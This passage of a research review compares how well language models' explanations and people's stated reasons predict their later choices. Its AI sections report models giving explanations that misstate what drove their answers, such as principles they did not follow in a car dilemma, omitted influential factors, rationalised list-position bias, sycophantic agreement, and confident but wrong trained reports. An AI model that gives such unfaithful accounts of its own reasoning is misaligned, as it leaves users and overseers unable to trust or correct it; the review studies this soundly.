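If a related question is nearly identical to the original, the observer can repeat the original answer. If it is too different, the explanation may not determine the answer. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. This explanation doesn't give the weight of a dollar bill, so the observer can't use it alone to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a bill. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for including such questions, because they mostly measure how well the observer knows the model's beliefs.

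Their own test uses real records that differ from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. When they allowed up to five differences for one model, its NSG fell. A score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how much the related inputs differed from the original.

Changing a single feature shows clearly whether that feature matters, but not whether an explanation captures how features work together, as when a lender counts a low income against an applicant only if the applicant also has debts. Changing one feature can also create an impossible case, and it is hard to say what any explanation implies about such a case. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, it changed one patient's age to between 30 and 39 but left her listed as having gone through menopause at 40 or later.

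Results also depend on how researchers write the questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people predict GPT-4's answers to seven kinds of related questions. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when only a quantity changed, as from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" They were right only 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president instead of a king. Explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +6 percentage points, depending on the kind of question. With 100 predictions for each kind, those differences could be due to chance.

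Hase and Potts filter their questions more strictly. When they have a model write the related questions, they keep only those on which the observer and the tested model disagree about the right answer. The observer then can't succeed by giving its own answer and has to rely on the explanation. This makes the test more sensitive, but the results come from cases chosen to be surprising, which may differ from those users usually meet.

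### Leaked answers and borrowed knowledge

Some earlier tests gave observers an explanation and asked them to predict the answer it was meant to justify. In an example from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a model was asked what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard. It chose "exhaustion" over "passing out" and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer can easily predict the answer from this explanation, but learns little about why the model chose that answer.

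Hase and colleagues say an explanation leaks if an observer can get the answer from it without seeing the question. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, so they don't treat leaking as a fault. They calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then average the two figures. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and bring a gain of 40 points, while the other 10 bring none. The ordinary gain is then 36 points, and the adjusted gain is 20.

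Asking the observer to predict the model's answer to a related question removes most of this problem, because the explanation gives away only the answer to the original question. But the explanation can still improve predictions by teaching the observer about the subject rather than the model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. Reasoning written by a small Llama model raised an observer's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting other models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help in predicting any model. To show that an explanation reveals something about the model that wrote it, researchers need to compare it with another model's explanation of the same answer.

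The same study tested whether fluent writing helps. Software picked out the part of the passage that had most influenced the model's answer. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template raised accuracy by about 14 points on average. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as smoother prose, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, perhaps because the rewriting lost details the observer needed.

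### Who makes the predictions

Strong observers tend to gain less from explanations because they predict well without them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. Both models could answer that they had too little information to predict, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

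An explanation can also improve an observer's predictions by correcting the observer's biases, without revealing much about the model. In Mayne and colleagues' data, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a changed answer in 35% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same without explanations, and in 18% with them. Any sensible argument for the original answer might have produced some of that improvement by making the observer less likely to predict a change.

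Explanations helped the 28 people in Hong and Roth's study much less than they helped the model observers. The people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that didn't affect the model's answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

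In this study, a model observer's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4 had seemed a good substitute for people in Chen and colleagues' test, but annotators in that test only had to judge what an explanation implied. Predicting what a model will say also depends on the observer's expectations about models, and people's expectations may differ from a model's.

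## How well language models' explanations predict their behaviour

A language model's explanations help observers predict how it will classify simple cases, but when the model has done something odd, its explanation of why doesn't seem to help them predict its behaviour.

### Predicting simple classifications

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on short descriptions from seven public datasets. The models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon quit, or which pedestrians a car should hit. Each model chose one of two answers and explained its choice. Five observer models then predicted that model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

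The explanations raised the observers' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) ranged from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Larger models did better only up to a point. Within the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with every increase in size, but Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%) scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). Letting models reason for longer made little difference to NSG.

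NSG also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every Gemma model's explanations made the observers less accurate, with an NSG of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. Mayne and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in too many ways to say why NSG varied between them. One plausible reason is that an explanation of a diagnosis can name a measurement, while an explanation of a moral choice tends to state a principle that the model may not follow.

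In one dilemma, four men would die if a car drove straight on and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, hitting the men again. Claude Opus 4.5's explanation was similarly misleading. The models seem to have been protecting the women, but each answered each version only once. A model choosing at random would hit the men both times in a quarter of cases, so being sure would require repeating both versions many times.

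Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The label is somewhat too strong, because some observers would have been wrong anyway, and the measure doesn't account for what they predicted without the explanation.

The models seem to have more trouble describing how they use medical and economic facts than demographic ones, so the failures don't look like attempts to hide social bias. Changing whether a patient had received radiation therapy made highly misleading explanations 83% more common when models predicted whether breast cancer would return. Changing someone's race, sex or age didn't make such explanations more common when models predicted people's incomes.

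### How much randomness excuses

For two models, Mayne and colleagues used the answer ceiling to work out the highest NSG any explanation could have achieved. The last column compares the shortfall from 100% that randomness makes unavoidable with the total shortfall.

| Model | NSG achieved | Highest possible NSG | Share of the shortfall due to randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 34% |
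| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 14% |

Randomness therefore explains only some of the observers' wrong predictions, though possibly slightly more than these figures suggest. The figures allow for chance in the answer that observers have to predict, but not in the answer that the model explained. For example, if Qwen usually calls a patient healthy but on one run says that he has heart disease, its explanation will support that diagnosis. The explanation may then mislead observers about similar patients, even if Qwen's answers about those patients never vary.

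An explanation could avoid this by stating that the decision was close, but Mayne and colleagues write that they never saw such uncertainty in a model's explanation.

### Own explanations and other models' explanations

An explanation might help observers just by giving them a sensible argument for the original answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

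| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Share of the gain that the other explanation achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |

A model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance in any model family, but explanations from any capable model could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit.

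In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. The next employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's answer for this employee correctly after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but incorrectly after reading Claude's.

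Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks. The Gemma models, which write no hidden reasoning before answering, also had an advantage, and so did GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that a model simply summarises its hidden reasoning.

It is harder to rule out a simpler alternative, that GPT-5.2 explains its answers from general associations without observing how it reached them. If it associates short tenure with quitting, that association will affect both its predictions and its explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, likewise, could have explained their choices from a general theory of what makes stockings good. Claude was explaining its own answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's, so the test compares the two models' accounts of themselves.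 A harder test would show Claude many of GPT-5.2's past answers and then ask it to explain GPT-5.2's next one.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In separate runs, each model learned from about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour and from the same number of examples of the other model's. A model with access to information about its own workings should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can after training on the same examples, but neither did.

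This weakens the case for self-knowledge but doesn't settle it, because the models were small and were making predictions instead of writing explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues that did find an advantage for the same two models, on a narrower task with hints planted in the prompt. The evidence so far shows that explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, but it doesn't show that the model got this information by observing its own processing.

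### Which explanations help

Hong and Roth's June 2026 study used pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages to compare two kinds of model-written explanation against quotations of the sentence or word that had most influenced the model's answer. The table shows how much each changed the accuracy of the observer, GPT-5-mini, in percentage points.

| What the observer read | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
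|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Explanation the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Quoting one sentence from the passage helped the observer much more than asking the model to explain its answer afterwards. The observer already had the whole passage, so the quotation mainly showed it which part was relevant. Quoting the top three sentences raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

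The reasoning that models wrote before answering helped most, but some of it may have made the prediction too easy. One follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning given to the observer already contained the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The observer dropped its guess of 1890 and correctly predicted that the model would find no answer.

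Reasoning has no such advantage in other tests. When Hong and Roth used general-knowledge questions in January 2026, the reasoning raised a weaker observer's accuracy by 30.2 points on average, and explanations written afterwards raised it by 31.5. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen models' explanations to the user were more helpful than their raw reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful parts of the reasoning may have been harder to find.

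In the January study, explanations also made observers less likely to assume that a model would repeat its first answer. With an explanation, observers predicted a repeat 20 to 30 percentage points less often when GPT-4's first answer was wrong and another model had written the follow-up question. In Mayne and colleagues' study, observers instead expected too many changes, and explanations reduced that error too.

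People in the January study gained only two points, equivalent to an NSG of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as models, but the evidence is stronger that explanations made people more confident.

### Whether models cite the factors that matter most

An explanation can help observers and still leave out something important. Pawar and colleagues tested for such omissions in their advisor and risk-rating tasks by changing both the three factors a model had cited and those it hadn't. They used eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, 100 invented clients and 100 invented prompts.

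Pawar and colleagues then gave each factor two scores. Its necessity is how often the decision changes when only that factor changes, for example when the client is old instead of young. Its sufficiency is how often the decision stays the same when that factor remains and the others are hidden or removed.

A factor can score high on necessity and low on sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose a model recommends an advisor who specialises in retired business owners. If making the client younger would change the recommendation, age is necessary. But given only the client's age, the model might recommend any advisor who works with retired people, so age is not sufficient.

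In the table, a correlation of 1 means a model ranked the three factors it cited in the same order as their scores, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. A stronger factor is one that scored higher than the weakest of those three.

| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
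| Responses omitting a factor with stronger necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses omitting a factor with stronger sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The 58% sounds worse than it is. Each client had 18 characteristics, which can form 816 groups of three, so if no scores were tied, a model citing three at random would omit a stronger factor in 815 cases out of 816. Chance also inflates the figure, because each score comes from only three runs and the highest score among the 15 uncited factors may be high by luck. The models' explanations clearly reflected some of what influenced them, but they left out other factors that mattered about as much. The three cited factors had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest uncited ones.

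The rates are lower for risky prompts partly because each prompt contained only three or four risks, so the models had little to omit. Even for these prompts, the models most often named jailbreak attempts, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety rules, perhaps because these sounded most alarming. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected their ratings more.

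More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. It omitted a client characteristic with stronger sufficiency in 76% of responses with reasoning off and in 40% at the highest setting. Its ranking of the factors it cited did not improve steadily with more reasoning.

The instructions may have made the task harder. Models had to consider both what would happen if a factor were different (necessity) and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome (sufficiency), then give a single ranking. In the advisor task, rankings of the cited factors by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so one ranking could rarely match both.

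### Explaining unusual behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour that was hard to explain. They ran each prompt 30 times, taking most of them from real chatbot conversations. They usually had Claude Opus 4.6 identify something unexpected in the responses. Claude then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. They found Gemma's mistake about randomNum this way.

In another case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, in all 30 runs, and reasoned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. This closely resembles the stocking experiment, in which shoppers favoured the rightmost pair but gave its quality as their reason.

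Karvonen and colleagues tested such explanations more widely by asking Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved unusually. Five observer models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. They did no better with the explanation than with the conversation alone.

Explanations drawn from a model's internal activity didn't help predict its behaviour either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that translate this activity into descriptions or answers to questions. It scored 0.814 without them and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The descriptions often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a claim that one caused the other.

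Karvonen and colleagues then trained each of the two Qwen models on the results of more than 20,000 investigations. The trained models wrote detailed reports that named causes of the behaviour and described edits that would remove it. These reports helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The reports were specific and confidently worded but often wrong, so they could lead a strong observer to abandon a prediction it would have got right.

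### Why the results conflict

Differences between the models can't explain why Mayne and colleagues found a benefit and Karvonen and colleagues found none, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had a normalized simulatability gain (NSG) of 29.2% in Mayne and colleagues' study. However, Karvonen and colleagues ran it without its thinking mode.

The strength of the observers explains only part of the conflict. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations reduced errors by about a third for the three weaker observers and by just under a quarter for the two stronger ones. Observers stronger than these might gain even less. But in Karvonen and colleagues' study, untrained explanations didn't help the weak observers either.

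The tasks differ much more. Mayne and colleagues' cases were short lists of facts, with only one or two changed between cases, so an explanation could help just by naming the fact that mattered. In Karvonen and colleagues' cases, the cause of an unusual response could be almost anything in a long prompt. They also deliberately chose surprising behaviours, which probably excluded many cases where the obvious reason was correct.

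The baselines also differ. Mayne and colleagues' observers initially saw only the model's short answer, so an explanation gave them much new information. Karvonen and colleagues' observers saw the whole response, which could already contain much of the explanation's content.

In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations may also have helped partly by making observers expect answers to change less often. If answers stayed the same in 63% of all cases, the drop in gpt-oss-20b's false predictions of a change would account for its entire 10.9-point gain. This would also help explain why another model's explanation worked nearly as well.

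In Karvonen and colleagues' test, about half of the edits changed the behaviour, so making an observer expect fewer changes would bring little benefit. One of their tools made the observer expect fewer changes, which raised accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

Mayne and colleagues could measure this effect by giving observers an empty explanation, such as "the patient's overall profile supports this answer". If the empty explanation produced much of the gain, their results would be weaker evidence that models describe their own criteria correctly.

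For now, explanations seem useful for learning how a model usually treats loan applicants or patients. Editing the prompt and running the model again is a better way to find out why it did something strange. A full investigation of this kind cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars.

### Training models to give predictive explanations

Developers can also train models to write reasoning that predicts their behaviour. Hase and Potts call their method Counterfactual Simulation Training. In its main version, it works as follows:

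1. The researchers plant a cue in a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The model reasons and answers with the cue, and then again without it.
2. An observer reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue. It tries up to ten times to produce a version from which the observer predicts correctly.
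4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. The examples are weighted according to whether the reasoning helped or misled the observer, compared with seeing only the answer.

The method rewards a model for admitting that it followed a cue, not for ignoring it. In one example, a woman asked whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt said that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed and called the offence minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still answered no.

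Hase and Potts measure how often the observer correctly classifies answers that a cue changed, and how often it correctly classifies answers that a cue did not change. The score is the square root of the product of these two rates, so an observer that attributes every answer to the cue gets zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the share of influenced answers that the observer detected rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms.

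The score for Qwen3-235B rose much less on cues that argued against an answer, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. It rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer. Weak influence doesn't explain the difference, because the dissuading cues changed 18% of answers, nearly as many as the 22% changed by the favouring cues. Hase and Potts suspect that models have trouble with negation.

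The gains were also small, about 2 points of prediction accuracy, when the related questions contained no planted cue and instead changed a detail, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". On two of four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from its reasoning becoming more informative. Hase and Potts trained models separately for the two kinds of question and saw no sign that learning one helped with the other.

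Another approach trains a model's explanation to depend on the same words in the question as its answer does. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, sampled five explanations for each answer from small Llama models. They ranked the words in the question by their influence on the answer and on each explanation, then correlated the two rankings. On one dataset, the correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best, so a single explanation can badly misrepresent how well a model can explain itself. The researchers then trained the models to prefer the best explanation over the worst. The improvement in correlation carried over to other datasets but not to a different method of measuring influence, which suggests that the models had partly learned to score well on one measure.

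Training models to predict the effect of an edit, without explaining it, has transferred better. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on moral questions in which users gave their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false, although its training had not targeted such questions. Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, gave that answer in 67% and 12% of these cases respectively. But the larger Qwen model still recognised only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its verdict. This training also works only for causes that somebody has thought to ask about, whereas an explanation could reveal a cause nobody had considered.

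## How well people's reasons predict their behaviour

People often justify a judgment with a principle that they wouldn't apply to a similar case. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe a woman, Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, telling herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that almost everyone would do the same. But she would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen another customer keep the money, so someone who took her reasons at face value would wrongly expect her to excuse that customer.

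Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for spotting such cases. Would Dana have kept her view if she hadn't had these reasons? Would she have found them good enough if she hadn't wanted the money? The answers aren't conclusive, since a biased person can still find a good reason. But psychologists can test rough versions of both questions by arguing against people's reasons or changing whom the reasons favour.

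### Principles applied to new cases

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, asked 723 people in three studies about a story in which a brother and sister on vacation from college have sex once. Both are willing, they use two kinds of contraception, and they feel closer afterwards. Most people call this wrong. Some still do after admitting they can't say why, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

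Royzman, Kim and Leeman argued in 2015 that people who seem morally dumbfounded do have reasons. They asked participants whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and attributed the verdicts of those who doubted this to a harm principle. They also asked whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody, and attributed the verdicts of those who agreed to a norm principle. After follow-up interviews, they counted only one of 53 people as dumbfounded.

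McHugh and colleagues object that people can agree with a reason that played no part in their decision. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" They therefore want to attribute a judgment to a principle only if the person endorses the principle, mentions it unprompted and applies it elsewhere.

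| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 110 | 111 | 502 |
| Said "There is nothing wrong" | 20.0% | 32.4% | 24.9% |
| Of these, had endorsed a principle against the act | 54.6% | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| Of these, had endorsed a principle and also mentioned it | 4.5% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Said it was wrong but couldn't think of a reason | 18.2% | 18.9% | 17.5% |

More than half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the act had endorsed a principle that supposedly condemns it, so endorsement predicted their verdict poorly. But they weren't necessarily inconsistent. To count as endorsing the harm principle, someone only had to doubt that the pair would avoid harm, and a person can expect two adults to regret something without thinking it immoral. The norm principle is harder to reconcile with "There is nothing wrong", but the percentages combine the two principles,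 so they don't show how many of these people endorsed it.

People seldom mentioned harm unprompted. McHugh (2018) reports in the thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that 29 of the 87 people who endorsed the harm principle in the first study (33%) had mentioned harm when asked for their reasons, as had 23 of 85 (27%) in the second. The figures for the norm principle were higher, at 69% and 62%, partly because coders accepted "Incest is wrong" on its own as a statement of it. Some who endorsed the harm principle saw nothing wrong with the act, so had no reason to mention harm, but leaving them out would raise the 33% to no more than 39%. People gave their reasons before they saw the questions about harm, so some may have adopted this reason only when they read it, like the Irish voters who ticked reasons they had never written down.

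The second study also asked about other risky activities. Of the participants, 49.5% said it was wrong for two people to do something that could harm either of them, but only 23.4% said boxing was wrong and 2.7% said contact team sports such as rugby were wrong. One of the 111 participants applied the harm principle consistently to all three.

This result probably reflects the crude wording of the principle more than confused thinking. Participants who answered the general question before the two about sport judged risky activities more harshly, presumably because the questions about boxing and rugby reminded the others of exceptions. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm. People usually leave out exceptions when they state a principle, so an observer who applies it literally will make mistakes even if the person is sincere.

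Arguing against people's reasons rarely changed their verdicts. After giving a reason, participants read prepared replies to the common objections. Of those who had first judged the act wrong, 2 of 87 gave up that verdict in the first study, 12 of 79 in the second and 27 of 379 in the third. The rest seem to fail Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test, because they kept their conclusion after losing the argument for it. But they may not have thought that they had lost the argument, since most participants in the first two studies still doubted that the act was harmless after reading the replies.

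### Reasons that shift to fit a favourite

An employer who prefers men can cite education when the male candidate has more of it, and cite experience when he has more of that. Each reason sounds fair by itself. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of such reasoning about gender and race in hiring and college admissions. Participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, and so appeared unbiased to themselves and others.

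*Constructed Criteria* reports similar results for jobs that people associate with one gender. A slide presentation, *empirically based search practices*, summarises one of the experiments. Participants assessed a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. They rated the men's and women's credentials as equally strong, but considered a credential more important for the job when a man had it. The bias was greater among people who thought they were objective.

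Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a related study of college admissions by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002). Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank test scores above school achievement when a Black applicant had weaker test scores, and to reverse that order when the applicant had a weaker school record. Anyone who used a participant's first ranking to predict that participant's view of the next applicant would often have been wrong.

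People's general moral principles can shift in the same way. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked participants whether it is permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save more people. Political liberals were more likely to endorse consequentialism, the view that the result justifies the act, when the man's name was stereotypically white than when it was stereotypically Black. More conservative participants showed no such difference.

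The police-chief and name experiments compare groups of people who saw different versions, so they can't show that any particular person was inconsistent. Suppose 60% of people shown a well-educated man say that education matters most, but only 40% of people shown a well-educated woman do. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 20% of people would have answered differently had they seen the other version. The share could be as high as 100%, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out in the group totals.

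Showing each person both versions would avoid this problem, but comparing them can change the person's answer. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it had no effect when people judged the options together. It also reports that people's agreement with rules against harm affected their judgments of individual dilemmas, so the principles people endorse have some predictive value.

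Criteria that people state in advance may predict their decisions better than those they state afterwards. *Constructed Criteria* found that gender discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. Committing to the criteria probably helped to bring about the behaviour they predicted, so the result is a poor test of self-knowledge.

People can also follow a principle consistently without being able to state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had people judge pairs of moral dilemmas and then justify the difference between their verdicts. They could generally explain that causing harm by acting is worse than by failing to act, and that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. They also judged harm more severely when it was a means to a goal than when it was a foreseen side effect. This distinction helps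 predict their verdicts, but they generally didn't give it as a reason.

### Comparing stated weights with choices

To find out how much each of several factors matters to one person, psychologists use a method called policy capturing. They show the person many cases that vary on the same features, record a judgment of each, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce those judgments. For someone rating homes to rent, the equation might be

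rating = constant + w₁ × space + w₂ × light + w₃ × quiet + error

The researchers then ask the person how much each feature counted and compare the answer with the fitted weights.

Suppose a renter's choices imply weights of 0.6 for space, 0.3 for light and 0.1 for quiet, but the renter reports 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The two sets of weights correlate at 0.80. If the three features are independent and normally distributed with similar spreads, someone using the reported weights could predict the renter's choice between two homes about 88% of the time. A person can therefore report fairly inaccurate weights that still predict most of their choices.

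The fitted weights can be wrong too. If the larger homes in a study are always the quieter ones, regression can't separate the renter's preference for space from their preference for quiet. If the renter chooses differently when shown the same pair twice, the fitted weights will contain noise that even a perfect report couldn't match. This noise limits the measured accuracy of people's reports, much as unstable answers limit how well anyone can predict a model.

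Early results with this method were discouraging. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed them in 1971 and concluded that people tend to overstate the weight they give to minor factors and understate their reliance on a few major ones. Reilly and Doherty (1989) got a more favourable result by asking students to recognise their own fitted weights in a set that included other students'. Many succeeded, which suggests that people know more about their own judgments than they can express in numbers. Students could not have succeeded just by knowing what people in general care about, since that would give them no basis for choosing between their own weights and a classmate's.

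### Better results for everyday choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the features of each option. Many people take shortcuts, such as considering only the feature they care about most. In the 2025 experiments, only 40% of participants weighed all the features.

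Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that varied on nine features, such as kitchen quality or plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature and which of three shortcuts they had used. To keep the film choices from being purely hypothetical, the researchers made people watch the trailer for one film they had picked. The researchers then used a computer model to estimate each person's weights and method from their choices.

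| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Reported the right combination of shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have identified the right combination about 17% of the time. People evidently knew which factors had mattered to them better than they knew how they had combined those factors.

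The correlations for homes were higher than most specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the experiment to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32.

However, the conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the screen listed the nine features that could influence their choices. Nothing alerted the shoppers in the stocking study to the position of the stockings. Accurate reports about kitchens and traffic noise don't show that people would notice an influence that nobody had listed for them.

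People's accuracy also varied greatly, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention, experience with the type of choice and how much insight people thought they had, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. Someone's confidence in their self-knowledge is therefore little help in deciding whether to believe their account.

### Whether a stranger could do as well

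Nisbett and Bellows (1977) tested the idea that people explain themselves from a general theory instead of looking inward. Participants read a file about a woman applying for a counselling job, then judged her on several qualities. Different versions of the file included or left out details such as her good looks or her spilling a cup of coffee. Participants said how much each detail had affected their judgments, while observers who hadn't read the file guessed what the effects would be. The two groups gave similar answers, which were mostly wrong except about what had influenced judgments of her intelligence.

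This supports the idea, but the study has the same weakness as the hiring experiments. The researchers calculated the true effect of each detail by comparing groups. If the spilled coffee made half of the participants like her more and the other half like her less, the average effect would be zero, and every participant who truthfully reported an effect would have looked mistaken.

Morris and colleagues could avoid this because they had estimated each person's weights separately. They showed each new participant all the choices one original participant had made, and paid the new participants according to how accurately they inferred that person's weights and shortcuts. The original participants were not paid for accuracy but still did better. Their average correlations were 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. They were also 24% to 35% more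 likely to identify the right combination of shortcuts.

People therefore knew something about their own choices that an attentive stranger couldn't work out from watching them. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people learned this by introspection, but people may instead have relied on what they knew about themselves before the experiment. Someone who has hated living in noisy homes can report that quiet matters to them without observing a decision in progress. Observers of a similar age, race or background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers, which Morris and colleagues count against this explanation. But this isn't strong evidence, because two people with the same background can have lived in very different homes.

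In two German surveys, researchers asked 3,493 people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and then explain their answers. Respondents mostly wrote about risks they had chosen to take, such as changing careers, investing money or having surgery. Among those who mentioned identifiable risks, 53% clearly described ones they had taken and only 2% described ones they had avoided. They seem to have judged their attitude to risk by looking back at what they had done, much as someone else judging them might.

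Coders who read only the explanations could partly infer the rating each person had given. Their estimates correlated with the actual ratings at 0.27, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The correlation was higher in the survey that also asked whether the risks had been worthwhile (0.33 versus 0.21). This extra information may have helped because a regretted gamble and a successful one can look identical from outside.

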